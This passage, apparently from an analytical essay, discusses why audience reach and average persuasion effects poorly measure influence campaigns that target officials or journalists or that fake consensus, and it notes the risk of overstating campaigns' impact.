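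The graph can't supply τ(c) either. People in the same community may disagree about the issue, and even when an analyst knows their views, experimental results are inconsistent about who is easiest to persuade. In the 2025 British experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 among people who had disagreed with the message beforehand. But Bai and colleagues found that short messages worked better on people who already supported the policy.

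### When a small audience is enough

Some campaigns can achieve their aims without changing many people's minds. Their operators may want to get a subject into the news, make an opinion look more common than it is, or influence a few officials. Even a perfect estimate of reach multiplied by average persuasive effect would not measure whether such a campaign succeeded.

Audience size is an especially poor guide to a campaign's consequences when the audience includes officials. Suppose a town council is split 5 to 4 over the new waterworks, and messages from a fake plumber persuade one of the five to switch sides. The campaign has reached and persuaded only one person, but it has changed the decision. A campaign that gained 100 supporters among a million people might change nothing. An analyst could weight each person by their power over the decision, but couldn't get those weights from the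 social graph, because a councillor may have fewer followers than a local blogger.

When a campaign tries to create the appearance of consensus, its share of what people see is a more useful measure than the size of its audience. If 200 residents read a forum where 30 of the 40 commenters are fake, the reach is only 200, but each reader sees a false majority of three to one. On a social network, the fake accounts' follower lists could help measure this share. Finding out whether the false majority convinces readers would still require an experiment.

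Getting a subject into the news usually involves a large audience, but that audience belongs to the news outlets. A post that 50 people see, including a journalist, might lead to an article with 500,000 readers. Counting only the first 50 would miss nearly everyone, which is a reason to measure the article's audience too. The analyst also needs evidence that the journalist got the story from the campaign.

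These aims could be used to explain away any failure, because almost any post with 50 viewers could have been meant for an official or a journalist. Concluding that a small campaign succeeded requires separate evidence, such as a changed decision, an article that repeats the campaign's claims, or messages showing whom the operators were trying to reach.

Eady and colleagues also suggest that the Russian posts may have had their largest effect by convincing Americans that the campaign had worked, which damaged trust in elections. A news report that presents the number of people potentially exposed as the number influenced could add to that damage.
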